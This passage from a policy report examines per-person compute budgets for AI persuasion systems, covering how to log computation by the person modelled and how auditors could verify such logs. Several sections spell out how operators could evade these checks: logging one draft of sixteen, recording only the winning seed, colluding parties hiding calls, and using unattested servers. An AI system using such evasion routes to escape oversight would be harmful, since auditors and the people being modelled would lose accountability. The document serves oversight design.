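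A measurement can also miss selection entirely. Beirami and colleagues mention several projects that train a model to write, on its first attempt, the kind of answer best-of-n selection would have chosen. An operator could run a large search over many past conversations, train a new model on the selected answers and then send each donor a single draft. A measurement taken at the time of sending would show zero bits of selection and about 1,100 tokens, plus the profile.

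Person-directed tokens are probably the best basic unit for a first version of a per-person budget, because providers already record them and one person's count barely depends on anyone else's. The operator should also report the number of candidates and explain what the scorer rewards. A regulator would learn much more from a report of 49,000 tokens and 16 drafts ranked by predicted persuasiveness than from a figure of 4 × 10¹⁶ operations or 2.6 bits alone.

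## Recording computation by the person it concerns

An operator needs records organized by donor to report 49,000 tokens and 16 drafts for one donor. Model providers already count tokens, but they group the counts by caller because the caller pays the bill. Their records don't link a count to the person the computation was about.

### What providers already record

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference by how close they are to practical use, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative." Fifteen received the top rating, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. One is counting the tokens each request uses. Anthropic, for example, returns separate counts of input, output, cache and reasoning tokens with every response. Another is tracing requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, though customers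 can arrange for it to keep less, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Energy use per request got the lowest rating because none of the four companies reports it.

Rate limits are also used everywhere, but they are far too loose to protect one person. Anthropic's first tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. The persuasion run described earlier used 32 requests and about 44,000 input tokens, so under these limits an account could complete one run every 90 seconds, or nearly 1,000 a day, all aimed at the same donor. The fourth tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute, enough for about 125 runs a minute.

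"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider has the underlying technology in production. Ansari assumed in these ratings that whoever deploys the model cooperates, and therefore also judged how well each mechanism would work against each kind of person who might evade a rule, at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, but none were adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

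The ratings for deployers matter most here, because the operator of a persuasion system is usually a deployer. Token accounting was not rated adequate against deployers at any level. Of the six monitoring mechanisms, only account tracing was rated adequate against them, and only at the lowest level. A well-resourced deployer can run a model on its own machines, where no provider counts the tokens. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgments, although a second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

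### Following one letter

For example, a charity might use a fundraising application to write to a donor. The application sends its requests through a broker, a company that forwards each one to whichever model provider is cheapest at that moment. The broker might send ten of the 16 drafting requests to one provider and six to another.

The application can record who the donor is, why the charity is writing, how many drafts it requested and how it ranked them, along with the token counts it receives. But it may not receive the full reasoning. According to Ansari, OpenAI returns only summaries of its models' reasoning. The application might therefore record that a model generated 1,500 reasoning tokens, with no way to determine whether they concerned the donor's finances or the letter's grammar.

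The broker knows which provider handled each request. If it uses its own account with the providers, their records list the broker as the caller instead of the application, and the charity doesn't appear in them.

Each provider has reliable token counts but very little context about how the tokens were used. The prompt may include the donor's name, but it may also include the names of her late husband and the charity's director, and no field identifies which person is being modeled. Searching prompts for names would be unreliable and intrusive. Neither provider can see that its drafts were part of a set of 16.

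Cloud platforms that host other companies' models also keep records. For some Anthropic models, Google logs prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's own retention policy. Google also offers customers a fuller request log for hosted models, but only on certain regional connections. It stores that log in a database table belonging to the customer, which could be the company being audited.

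The providers don't need to know who the donor is. The application can create one random number for the run and attach it to all 32 requests. The broker passes the number on, and each provider stores it beside the token counts. Only the application keeps a record connecting the number to the donor. An auditor can check the donor's total by asking both providers for the token counts stored under that number. Software engineers already use similar identifiers to follow a request through several services when debugging.

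### A usable log entry

A useful log would have one main entry for each run, with the purpose of the computation. Each model request within the run would have a shorter entry with the amount of computation it used.

| Field | Example | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A pseudonym for the donor | The application |
| Caller | The fundraising company's account | The provider, or the broker if it uses its own account |
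| Initiator | A weekly campaign scheduled by the charity's staff | The application |
| Declared purpose | Persuasion: donation | The application |
| Scorer | Donation predictor, version 3 | The application |
| Candidates | 16 drafts compared, one sent | The application |
| Usage | Fresh input, cache reads, reasoning and output, for each model | The provider, which returns the counts to the caller |
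| Parent request | The number of the run or job that led to this request | The application, if every service passes the number on |

Most of the fields that show whether computation is directed at a person can come only from the application. If a regulator relied only on providers, it would get accurate totals, but not for each person. Applications could supply detailed entries, but the companies that run them have the strongest reason to understate the computation. Using both sources allows some cross-checking, though it can't prove that the application declared every run.

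The pseudonym needs some care. A simple way to make one is to hash the donor's email address, meaning to convert it into a fixed string of characters with a public formula. That gives weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A keyed hash is better:

pseudonym = H(secret key, donor's identifier).

The same donor always gets the same pseudonym, so the operator can add up entries across all its suppliers, but nobody without the key can test guesses about whom a pseudonym belongs to. If each operator has its own key, nobody can match two operators' logs by pseudonym. This protects privacy but also prevents a regulator from adding up the compute that several operators used on one donor. To make that total possible, the operators would need a shared key, probably held by an independent body, which would be an attractive target for hackers.

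Operators should choose each purpose from a short official list, since a phrase such as "improving the experience" could describe almost anything. The list would follow the exemptions, with entries such as tasks the user requested, safety, fraud prevention and persuasion. Operators should log exempt work too, at least as totals, or they could label a search as exempt and leave no record of it. The scorer field should identify a stored version of the program, so an auditor can rerun old drafts through it.

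AI agents make the initiator harder to record. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, the credentials that programs use to identify an account. If an agent that researches holidays shares a key with one that rehearses sales pitches, the provider can't tell their requests apart in its records. Also, no standard is in use for verifying a chain of delegation, in which a person instructs one agent and that agent instructs another. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for granting access, handles one such step well but not several. The parent field would let an auditor follow the chain inside one company, but once a request crosses into another company, the auditor would depend on that company to preserve the link.

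### Background jobs, households and groups

An overnight job may model thousands of people, so the operator needs to create an entry for each person as the job runs. If the operator sends short profiles of 50 donors in one request and asks which approach would suit each donor, the application can count the tokens in each donor's profile and in the answer about them toward that donor's total. It can leave the shared instructions out of the individual totals, as with the fundraising manual discussed earlier.

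Computation should be recorded when it happens, even if the result is stored and used later. If an operator builds a detailed profile in March and uses it for a letter in June, the computation belongs in the March entry. The June entry should link to the March one, because otherwise the letter would seem to have taken very little computation.

One person may also have several accounts. A donor could use a work address for one gift and a personal address for another, and a companion app's user might open a second account after forgetting a password. Requiring operators to find all such matches would push them to collect more data about the people the rule is meant to protect. A more reasonable rule would require an operator to link two accounts in the log only if it links them to target someone. Otherwise, it could count the tokens for each account separately.

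Several people in a household can share one account or receive one letter. When a system predicts how a couple will respond together, the operator could enter the full number of tokens for each person and mark the entries as joint, so that the tokens count only once toward the operator's total. Halving the number for each person would let the operator do twice as much modeling of the couple under the same per-person limit. A shared television account is simpler to treat as one subject until the system starts to distinguish the people using it. If the system can detect that a child is watching and changes its choices accordingly, the operator can keep a separate entry for the child.

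Some systems work at the level of a group. *CORAL* (2026) describes an AI agent that adjusts a recommender system by dividing a fixed budget of candidate items among the sources that supply them. The agent can divide the budget differently for each segment of users. For new users, who have short histories, it moved budget towards sources that rely on content and current context. That computation concerns a segment, so the log should record it under the segment, with the segment's size and definition, which an auditor would need to apply the earlier rule for group models.

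A production system may not record how many tokens it uses. *CORAL* estimates token use from the size of the prompts and responses because its production system did not log it. The estimate is about ten model requests per cycle, each with roughly 1,500 input and 2,500 output tokens, or 40,000 tokens per cycle.

### Budgets that advertisers already use

Large advertising systems have been deciding how much computation to spend on each request for years. In *DCAF*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba described a system for display advertising on its shopping site Taobao. They objected to the usual practice of spending the same amount on every request, because some requests are worth much more than others, and proposed "personalized" computation instead.

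Whenever a shopper opens a page with an ad, the system decides how many candidate ads a large model should score. Scoring more ads usually finds a more profitable one, with diminishing returns. A smaller model estimates the revenue at each level of effort from the shopper's profile and behavior, the context and the current load on the system. The system then picks the option with the highest value of

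expected revenue − λ × computation,

where λ is an internal price for computation. When demand rises, the system can raise λ until total use fits the available machines. The invented figures below show how this works with a price of 0.01 cents per ad scored.

| Ads scored | Cost of computation | Shopper A: revenue, then net value | Shopper B: revenue, then net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 cent | 3.0, 2.0 | 5.0, 4.0 |
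| 200 | 2 cents | 3.5, 1.5 | 8.0, 6.0 |
| 400 | 4 cents | 3.8, −0.2 | 11.0, 7.0 |

The system might score 100 ads for shopper A and 400 for shopper B. A ceiling called MaxPower limits the computation for any single request. If MaxPower falls to 200 ads during a sale, the system scores only 200 for B. A feedback controller adjusts the ceiling according to response times and failures. Taobao used the system for its main display advertising traffic, and Jiang and colleagues report that it maintained business results with 20% less computation.

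A later system at JD.com, another Chinese retailer, coordinates this decision across several stages of choosing an ad. In a four-week test, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2025, *MaRCA*) found that it raised advertising revenue by 16.67% compared with fixed rules, without extra computation. The system now handles hundreds of billions of ad requests a day.

This is good evidence that companies can budget computation request by request, at enormous scale and without noticeable delay. But MaxPower applies to each request separately, so a shopper who opens the site 50 times a day gets 50 allowances. To budget per person, the system would also have to keep a running total for each shopper and check it before choosing how many ads to score, much as the fair schedulers described earlier keep a counter for each client.

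The purpose would be quite different, though. Both systems use the most compute on the people they expect to bring in the most revenue, and a per-person cap would restrict that use. The 16.67% gain roughly indicates how much a company might lose if it could no longer vary the compute it uses between requests, although it would lose much less under a high cap.

These systems also don't measure the cost of each request directly. Direct cost data is scarce, so Jiang and colleagues sort simulated requests into groups, run each group at a steady rate and calculate

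cost per request = share of capacity used × machines × cores per machine ÷ requests per second.

If ten machines with 64 cores each run at 50% of capacity while handling 1,000 requests a second, each request uses 0.32 core-seconds on average. This estimate works well for planning, but a log based on it would record the average computation for similar requests, not what the system did for one shopper. Counting the ads scored for that shopper would be more exact.

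Keeping a full entry for every ad request would be excessive. At 200 bytes each, 100 billion entries a day would fill 20 terabytes, mostly with records of trivial choices between banners. For high-volume systems that use little compute per request, a daily total for each person would probably be enough, with full entries kept only for runs that generate text, simulate the person or exceed a set number of candidates.

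### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but this duty has not yet taken effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

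Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so some political persuasion systems would have to keep logs. It would usually not cover an ordinary fundraising application or shopping assistant, however much computation the system used on one person.

The required log content would not help much either. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result, but they need not include computation, candidates or scorers.

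Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, as the European Commission's *Article 26* explains. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* reproduces the full wording, which limits this to logs "under their control." When a provider runs the computation, a campaign could keep its own log for six months while the provider deleted the matching records after 30 days. A rule for per-person records would have to set the same minimum period for both.

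Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that two standards for AI logging were unfinished, with the international one in final draft and the European one open for comment. The international draft includes an information model for logged events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. That model would be a sensible place to define optional fields for the subject and the number of candidates. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide to the Act's record-keeping duties.

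The European Union's amendments also let its AI Office order an operator under its supervision to retain any data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. Such an order could preserve evidence in a particular investigation, but it wouldn't recover entries the operator never created.

### The privacy cost of keeping count

A log of who is being modeled is itself a sensitive profile. An entry from a debt-advice service or an addiction charity reveals something about the subject even if it contains no message, and so do forty entries from a companion app between midnight and 4 a.m. Totals alone could also be misused. If companies spend the most computation on the people they expect to earn the most from, a list of totals ranks people by how profitable they seem to be, and a scammer would probably target those at the top first.

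Ansari regards monitoring individual queries as legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and considers it unresolved whether privacy laws such as the GDPR allow records detailed enough for effective enforcement. People who support rules for training large models may not support records of everyday use. A log organized by the person concerned is more intrusive in one respect, because it records activity about someone who may never have used the system.

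The log should contain as little as possible. Tokens and drafts can be counted without storing their text, and a purpose can be recorded as "requested task" without noting that the task was about a medical condition. Pseudonyms reduce the damage from a leak, but the operator can still link them to people, so the entries generally remain personal data for the operator.

A regulator could avoid collecting individual records by asking for aggregate reports. A charity with 10,000 donors might report that last month it used fewer than 50,000 tokens on each of 9,600 donors, between 50,000 and a million on each of 390, and more than a million on each of the remaining ten. This would show how concentrated its effort was without naming anyone, although staff could probably guess who the ten were. Such reports would help the regulator learn what normal practice looks like before setting a limit. An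 auditor would still need the charity's individual records to check a particular donor's total or the report itself.

Keeping entries for a short time limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find, but the entries have to last through the budget period and the audit that follows. If the budget is monthly and audits happen every three months and take a month to complete, that is about four months. After that, the operator could delete the details and keep only a total, or destroy the secret key so that nobody could readily connect old pseudonyms to people. The drawback is that someone who discovers a year later that a company had targeted them would find the evidence gone.

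The person being modeled could also keep the log. A companion app could send a record of each night's computation to the user's phone and delete its own copy. The user would then decide whether to show it to an auditor. This suits people who have an account and know that the system exists, but a donor who has only ever received letters would have no way to get the record. Auditors would also see records only from people who volunteered them, and those people may not be typical. The operator would still have to keep a running total so that it could stop at the limit.

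The most workable arrangement is probably for operators to keep detailed entries for a few months, publish aggregate figures and give people their own records on request. The GDPR already gives people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, so handling these requests would not need an entirely new procedure. Operators would have to check carefully who was asking, because an employer or a jealous partner might want to see the person's log.

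## Verifying that the records are true and complete

A donor who asks a charity for its log entries about her can't tell from them whether the token counts are right or whether the charity left out some runs. An auditor has to check both. A log is accurate if a run entered as 49,000 tokens used 49,000, and complete if it includes all the computation it should. Researchers have made much more progress on checking accuracy, mainly because customers who pay for AI by the token want to know they aren't being overcharged.

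### Audits of hidden reasoning tokens

Providers could most easily overcharge for hidden reasoning tokens, because they bill for them but usually return only a summary. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, found that hidden tokens often make up more than 90% of the tokens on a bill. OpenAI's o1 generated about 39 reasoning tokens for every answer token.

One proposed audit, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), makes the provider commit to its hidden reasoning without revealing it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token into a fingerprint, a list of numbers reflecting the meaning of the token and its block. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing each fingerprint and repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any token would change the root,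 so the root commits the provider to the whole set.

A customer who suspects an inflated bill picks a block and some of its tokens at random. The provider reveals the tokens' fingerprints and the neighboring hashes the auditor needs to recompute the root. If the roots match, those tokens were in the original set. Two small trained models then estimate whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer, which should catch meaningless filler. In tests, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were forgeries.

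*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a system that learns from examples the provider releases, then predicts the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and the answer. In one test, about 64% of its predictions were within 33% of the true count, the researchers' threshold for a correct prediction. That is too imprecise to settle a dispute over one request, though it might reveal a pattern over thousands.

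A statistical audit by Velasco and colleagues applies when the customer can read the reasoning. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider could report a split with more tokens than its model produced. The auditor estimates how many tokens each text should contain, adds up the differences between the reported and estimated counts over many requests, and flags the provider if the total passes a threshold that an honest provider would rarely reach.

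Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested all three audits against a dishonest provider.

| Audit | Evidence that the provider controls | Inflation that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | The reasoning in the hash tree | 1,469% on average |
| PALACE | The answer and the training examples | 247% on average |
| Statistical audit | The reported counts | 50.85% in total |

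At the CoIn figure, a provider could turn an honest $100 bill for reasoning into one of about $1,569. All three audits failed because the firm under audit supplied the evidence. A matching root proves that the provider committed to certain reasoning, but not that a model generated it. The provider could also run the audit privately first and submit only reports that would pass. Choosing CoIn's scoring model after the provider had committed reduced the pass rate for fabricated reasoning from 73% to at most 28%, but the provider still controlled what the auditor saw.

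### Why a cap reverses the problem

A provider that bills by the token benefits from a high count, and Sun and colleagues warn customers about inflated token counts, unnecessary model calls and cheap models passed off as expensive ones. An operator under a per-person compute cap benefits from a low count, so a regulator enforcing the cap would have to worry about unreported tokens and calls, and about powerful models passed off as small ones.

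The billing audits are poorly suited to detecting unreported compute. If a fundraiser generates 16 drafts and builds a hash tree from only one of them, every check on the tree will pass. PALACE makes its prediction from an answer, and the auditor has no answer for an undisclosed draft. A regulator could reverse the statistical audit to look for counts that are too low, but Hoque and colleagues found that its estimates tend to be too high on ordinary reasoning text. Honest reports already look low by comparison, so the reversed audit would probably flag honest firms for underreporting.

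Invoices are useful for checking whether usage logs are complete. A provider that rents out a model wants payment for every token, so it has little reason to understate a customer's usage. If a charity logs 2 million tokens in March but its invoices show 30 million, it needs to explain the difference. But the comparison won't show whether the charity recorded a sales pitch as a grammar check. It also doesn't work for an operator that runs an open model on its own machines, or for an AI developer that runs its own chatbot, because neither receives an invoice.

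In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish checking that declared uses of computation follow the rules from establishing that there are no undeclared uses. A single audit can easily confuse the two. The second task requires accounting for the activity of known data centers and looking for hidden ones. Their paper concerns agreements between states, covering thousands of chips running for months, but the same distinction applies to a charity's log. Most of the available technology is for checking declared uses.

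### Attested machines

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and even from its owner. It can also produce attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which program is running. As Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the hardware computes a digest of the software and settings loaded at the start and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor compares this digest with the digest of a program they have already reviewed. If the two match, the machine started with the reviewed program.

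That program could run the model, count the tokens and sign a receipt for each request. It has to count the tokens where the model runs. Hoque and colleagues point out that a separate protected counter would issue a valid receipt for whatever text the provider gave it, including invented reasoning. An operator under a cap would give the counter only part of the text, and the receipt would understate the tokens used.

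Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to read the code to learn what it does. The evidence also covers only the machine that produced it, so an operator could show inspectors a compliant, attested service and run its persuasion system on a separate server without attestation.

Shiina and colleagues come closest to a complete log. Their system, CORDE, logs private data leaving an AI service, for instance when an agent sends a search query to another company. Before releasing any data, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason, and waits for confirmation from the log. On an Nvidia H100 chip, this added 0.44% to the time an agent took on tasks with frequent calls to outside services. A similar program could block the simulation of a donor until the log had confirmed an entry for it. This would be a new use of the design, because CORDE doesn't record computation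 that stays inside the protected machine.

An operator might also keep two genuine logs, both of which would pass attestation, and write entries to one while showing the donor the other. To prevent this, CORDE gives each log a permanent cryptographic key, and the program running the model reports which log it writes to. The donor can then check that they are reading that log.

CORDE also encrypts stored conversations and releases the key only to verified programs connected to the right log. This could make the server in the next room much less useful, because it couldn't read the conversations it needed to model the user. The encryption would work best for a companion app that collects all its data inside the protected system. It would help less with a charity that already has 20 years of a donor's letters in an ordinary database, because the charity could copy them to any machine.

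Microsoft already uses some of this technology to offer confidential inference, and Shiina and colleagues report similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Large models have been harder to cover. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, protected execution on AI chips did not yet support jobs that used several chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would.

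Petrie and colleagues propose going further by sealing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can monitor all data going in and out. If all suitable chips had one, an operator couldn't easily avoid the counter by switching machines. But the proposal left several technical problems to solve, and it would not cover the chips that companies already own unless someone retrofitted them.

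### Re-running a sample

An auditor can also check a log by rerunning some of the requests. The operator stores each request's prompt, model version, settings and output. The auditor picks entries at random, reruns them on a trusted machine and compares the results. If an entry shows 300 reasoning tokens and the rerun produces 2,000, the entry probably understates the compute used.

An honest repeat may not match the original, because batching causes rounding differences. *Vosti* (2026) lists other causes, such as how the server divides a long prompt and whether it reuses stored results. A tiny difference can change one word, and everything after it may change too.

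One of two good ways to deal with this is to remove the variation. Vosti, an inference system with formally verified behavior, does so at a speed comparable to ordinary systems when most of the work is generating text. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server work normally, checks the output in a consistent way, and goes back to correct it if the check gives a different result. The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted another method, which makes results independent of the batch.

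The alternative is to tolerate small differences between the original output and a repeat. *DiFR* (2025) describes replaying a request with the same random numbers. If the provider ran the model as claimed, the two outputs are very close, so even a subtly misconfigured model can be detected. The method needs no extra communication from the provider during inference, and the results show that it is already practical. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by guessing several tokens ahead.

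Random checks are effective against false entries. If an operator has falsified a fraction f of its log and the auditor re-runs k entries, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 1% of entries are false, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Each check uses 49,000 tokens, so all 300 would use under 15 million, which is a small amount of compute. However many entries the auditor checks, this method can't detect a run that was left out of the records.

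Re-running a log entry can also fail to reveal that the sender chose among several drafts. A number called a seed fixes the random choices that a model makes as it writes. Suppose a fundraiser generates 16 letters from 16 seeds, sends the best one and logs only its seed. When the auditor re-runs the entry, the model writes the same letter that the donor received, so the log appears correct. Assigning the seeds in advance would make hidden selection harder but not impossible, because the fundraiser could still get a different letter by making a small change to the prompt, such as moving a comma.

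The auditor also needs the model, the prompts and a secure place to run them. A developer may refuse to hand over a commercial model, and a donor may not want another organization reading her letters.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids some of these disclosures by letting a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secrets involved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the proof as a certificate that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input.

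For an AI log, the company would first publish a commitment to its model, like the root of a hash tree. After running a request, it would generate a proof that this model processed the committed prompt and produced a certain number of tokens. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the model, the donor's letters or the reasoning. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer.

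The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate the proofs. In *Sable* (2026), a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covered. The model took 1.86 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more, and the proof took about a minute and a half. At the same rate per token, proving the whole 49,000-token persuasion run would take nearly 20 minutes. Proving is far slower on ordinary processors. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a rate of 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, so proving a run of that length would take more than 14 hours.

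*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a lighter method with zkLLM, an earlier system that needed 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The new method commits to the model's intermediate calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals those along one path through the network, which an auditor can check in about 12 milliseconds. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof because the auditor checks only a small part of the computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports similarly low overhead for a 13-billion-parameter model, with 0.97% added to the inference time for the company and 0.12% for the verifier.

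A regulator could also ask for full proofs of only a few requests. If each proof takes 50 times as much compute as the inference, proving 1% of requests would raise the operator's total compute by about half, and proving one in a thousand would raise it by 5%. The operator would have to commit to every entry before it knew which ones the auditor would choose.

Even if proofs were perfect and took no compute to generate, each would cover only one request. Checking them would not reveal overnight simulations for which the operator never generated a proof.

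### Signed authorization for every call

Du and colleagues, who proposed the five token counts for AI bills, built a system called TokenProv. It starts from what the user authorized and follows each model call through the harness (the software that runs the agent), the broker and the model provider.

In the paper's example, a user wants an AI agent to draft and check a summary of a report. The user signs an authorization that allows at most two calls to a particular model and can also limit tokens, retries and spending. The harness gives each call a new identifier and signs a record linking the call to the authorization. The harness and the broker both sign when the call passes between them, as do the broker and the provider. The provider then issues a signed receipt for the tokens used. At the end, the harness and the broker sign a settlement and enter it in a ledger that nobody can rewrite.

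The auditor traces each call to the user's signature and matches the provider's acceptances to the receipts one to one. A duplicate or missing receipt breaks the match. The auditor then recalculates the bill from the verified charges and compares it with the copy the user kept.

If the harness adds a third call, it exceeds the authorization. If the broker drops a receipt, the provider can send its copy of the handoff directly to the auditor. Two companies hold evidence of each handoff, so neither can erase it alone. This improves on the other methods, which mostly check entries that the audited firm chose to include.

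TokenProv could help a regulator identify compute that a user requested. When someone asks an assistant to find a laptop, every search and draft would trace back to that person's signature. A regulator could provisionally exempt those calls. Any other work about the person would count toward the budget unless the operator could justify another exemption. In the fundraising case, the signature would belong to the charity's staff, so the entire run would count.

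However, a signature doesn't show what the computation was for. The authorization covers models, limits and prices, but not what a scorer rewards, so the laptop search would pass even if the assistant ranked its drafts by how likely each was to lead to a sale. A regulator could require the authorization to name a purpose and a scorer version, but the auditor would still have to inspect the scorer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a workflow can follow the policy and produce a correct bill while containing redundant calls.

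TokenProv adds modest overhead. In tests on five models, with eight calls per request, a service using TokenProv handled 94.4% to 107.4% as many requests per second as the same service without it. (Figures above 100% probably reflect varying load on the shared chips.) Its signatures and records took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request while the service was running, with some further work afterwards. A request with 32 calls, as many as the persuasion run used, needed about 146 kibibytes of evidence, so a million such runs would need roughly 150 gigabytes.

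Du and colleagues also attacked TokenProv with false bills, missing receipts and evidence moved from one call to another, and it rejected all 1,600 attempts. A simpler log that only authenticated individual records accepted the first attack in all 100 trials. Another comparison system, which checked the handoffs and matched the receipts, did as well as TokenProv on these attacks, so those two features seem to provide much of the protection.

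TokenProv's tests did not establish that providers count tokens honestly. The system is designed to verify the counts with either attestation or cryptographic proofs, but the speed measurements relied on the provider's signature. The timed proofs checked the accounting, the charge and the identity of the request, but not the model's calculations, and took about 148 milliseconds per call. Postponing them until an audit cut the protocol's immediate work on an eight-call request from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The hardware test protected only the signing key, and the counting ran outside the protected area.

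The larger gap is that companies can cooperate to hide a call. TokenProv's guarantees hold only for the evidence that reaches the auditor. When a broker and a provider colluded to attach evidence to the wrong call, the auditor rejected all 500 attempts because the harness had kept a signed handoff that contradicted them. But all 500 attempts passed when the harness and the broker colluded to hide a call, as did all 500 when the three parties agreed on a false but consistent history.

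Unrecorded calls are tolerable in a billing system, because the user normally isn't charged for them, but they are the main violation of a per-person budget. An operator that runs its own model can be the harness, the broker and the provider at once. When it starts a simulation of a user overnight, the user signs nothing at the start, no second company holds a copy of a handoff, and there is no independent acceptance to match with a receipt.

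A regulator could partly close this gap by requiring outside providers to send their acceptances directly to the auditor. A charity that rents its models could then hide a call only with the provider's help. The requirement wouldn't cover a charity that runs models on its own server.

### Accounting for total capacity

Computation that leaves no record still occupies a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that relies on this fact, called compute accounting. Inspectors first locate the relevant chips. The data center keeps a register of what those chips did, and the inspectors verify it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. They then subtract the verified work from the total chip-hours available. If too few hours remain for a prohibited project, they can conclude that it didn't happen on those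 chips.

Comparing records with meter readings is well suited to catching a secret training run, but modeling people takes far less computation. If a company's fleet handles 10 trillion tokens a day, and its meters and records together are accurate to within 1%, up to 100 billion tokens a day could go unexplained.

| Hidden activity | Tokens per person | Tokens per day | Share of the fleet's work |
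|---|---|---|---|
| One person profiled in a day | 49,000 | 49,000 | 0.0000005% |
| One million people in a day | 49,000 | 49 billion | 0.49% |
| One million people in a day, 1,000 drafts each | 2.5 million | 2.5 trillion | 25% |
| The same search spread over 30 days | 2.5 million | 83 billion | 0.83% |

The company could run the 16-draft persuasion system on a million people in one day, and the compute used would still be within the measurement error. Over a month, it could choose among 1,000 drafts for each of them and still be within the error. To detect the system's use on one person, the auditor would need measurements accurate to about five parts in a billion.

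If the errors vary randomly from day to day, they will partly cancel out over a few months of data, and a persistent excess of 0.49% may become visible. Collecting data for longer would not remove an error that always goes in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently the chips run.

The method works better on a small fleet, but not well enough. On a server that handles 100 million tokens a day, a 1% error could hide a million tokens a day, enough for about 20 persuasion runs. That many runs could be very useful to a fundraiser interested only in its wealthiest prospects.

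Assuming that the records are accurate to within 1% may also be optimistic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rates cloud billing records as deployable now, but notes that they miss privately owned machines and that nobody combines them across providers. Power meters are also available but give only coarse information. The best classifiers of chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but that is of little use for telling whether a chip is generating a fundraising letter or a recipe. Baker and colleagues list a related open research problem, which is to estimate how much power a declared job should draw and how fully it should use the chips.

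A meter built into the chip would be more exact. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, but its designers intended them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner. Secure versions still require research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips would have them.

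Even a perfect meter would count operations without identifying the person being modeled. An operator could record a million simulations as customer service, and the totals would still match the meter. An auditor would need to re-run some of the recorded computations, or read the code that created them, to find out what they were for.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring inference is difficult because inspectors have to know about every copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one data center and monitoring that center closely. This might work for a developer's most valuable systems, but not for an open model that anyone can download and run.

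### Inspectors, staff and whistleblowers

Technical checks can't establish that an operator has disclosed everything, so much of the remaining evidence has to come from people. Baker and colleagues identify six broad ways to verify an agreement. Two of these, whistleblower programs and staff interviews, are among the most ready to use because neither depends on new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to a data center can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

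Inspectors of a persuasion system should begin with the code that connects to the models. They need a list of every program and account that can send a request, and they need to check that all of those requests pass through the counter. A forgotten test account or a scheduled job with its own credentials could bypass it. Chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud contracts may point to machines that the list doesn't cover.

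Inspectors also need to read the scorer and the records of its training. These can show that the operator trained a "helpfulness" scorer on donations, or trained its model on the winners of an earlier search. A daily token log would reveal neither. Where attestation is available, inspectors can confirm that a given machine is running the program they read.

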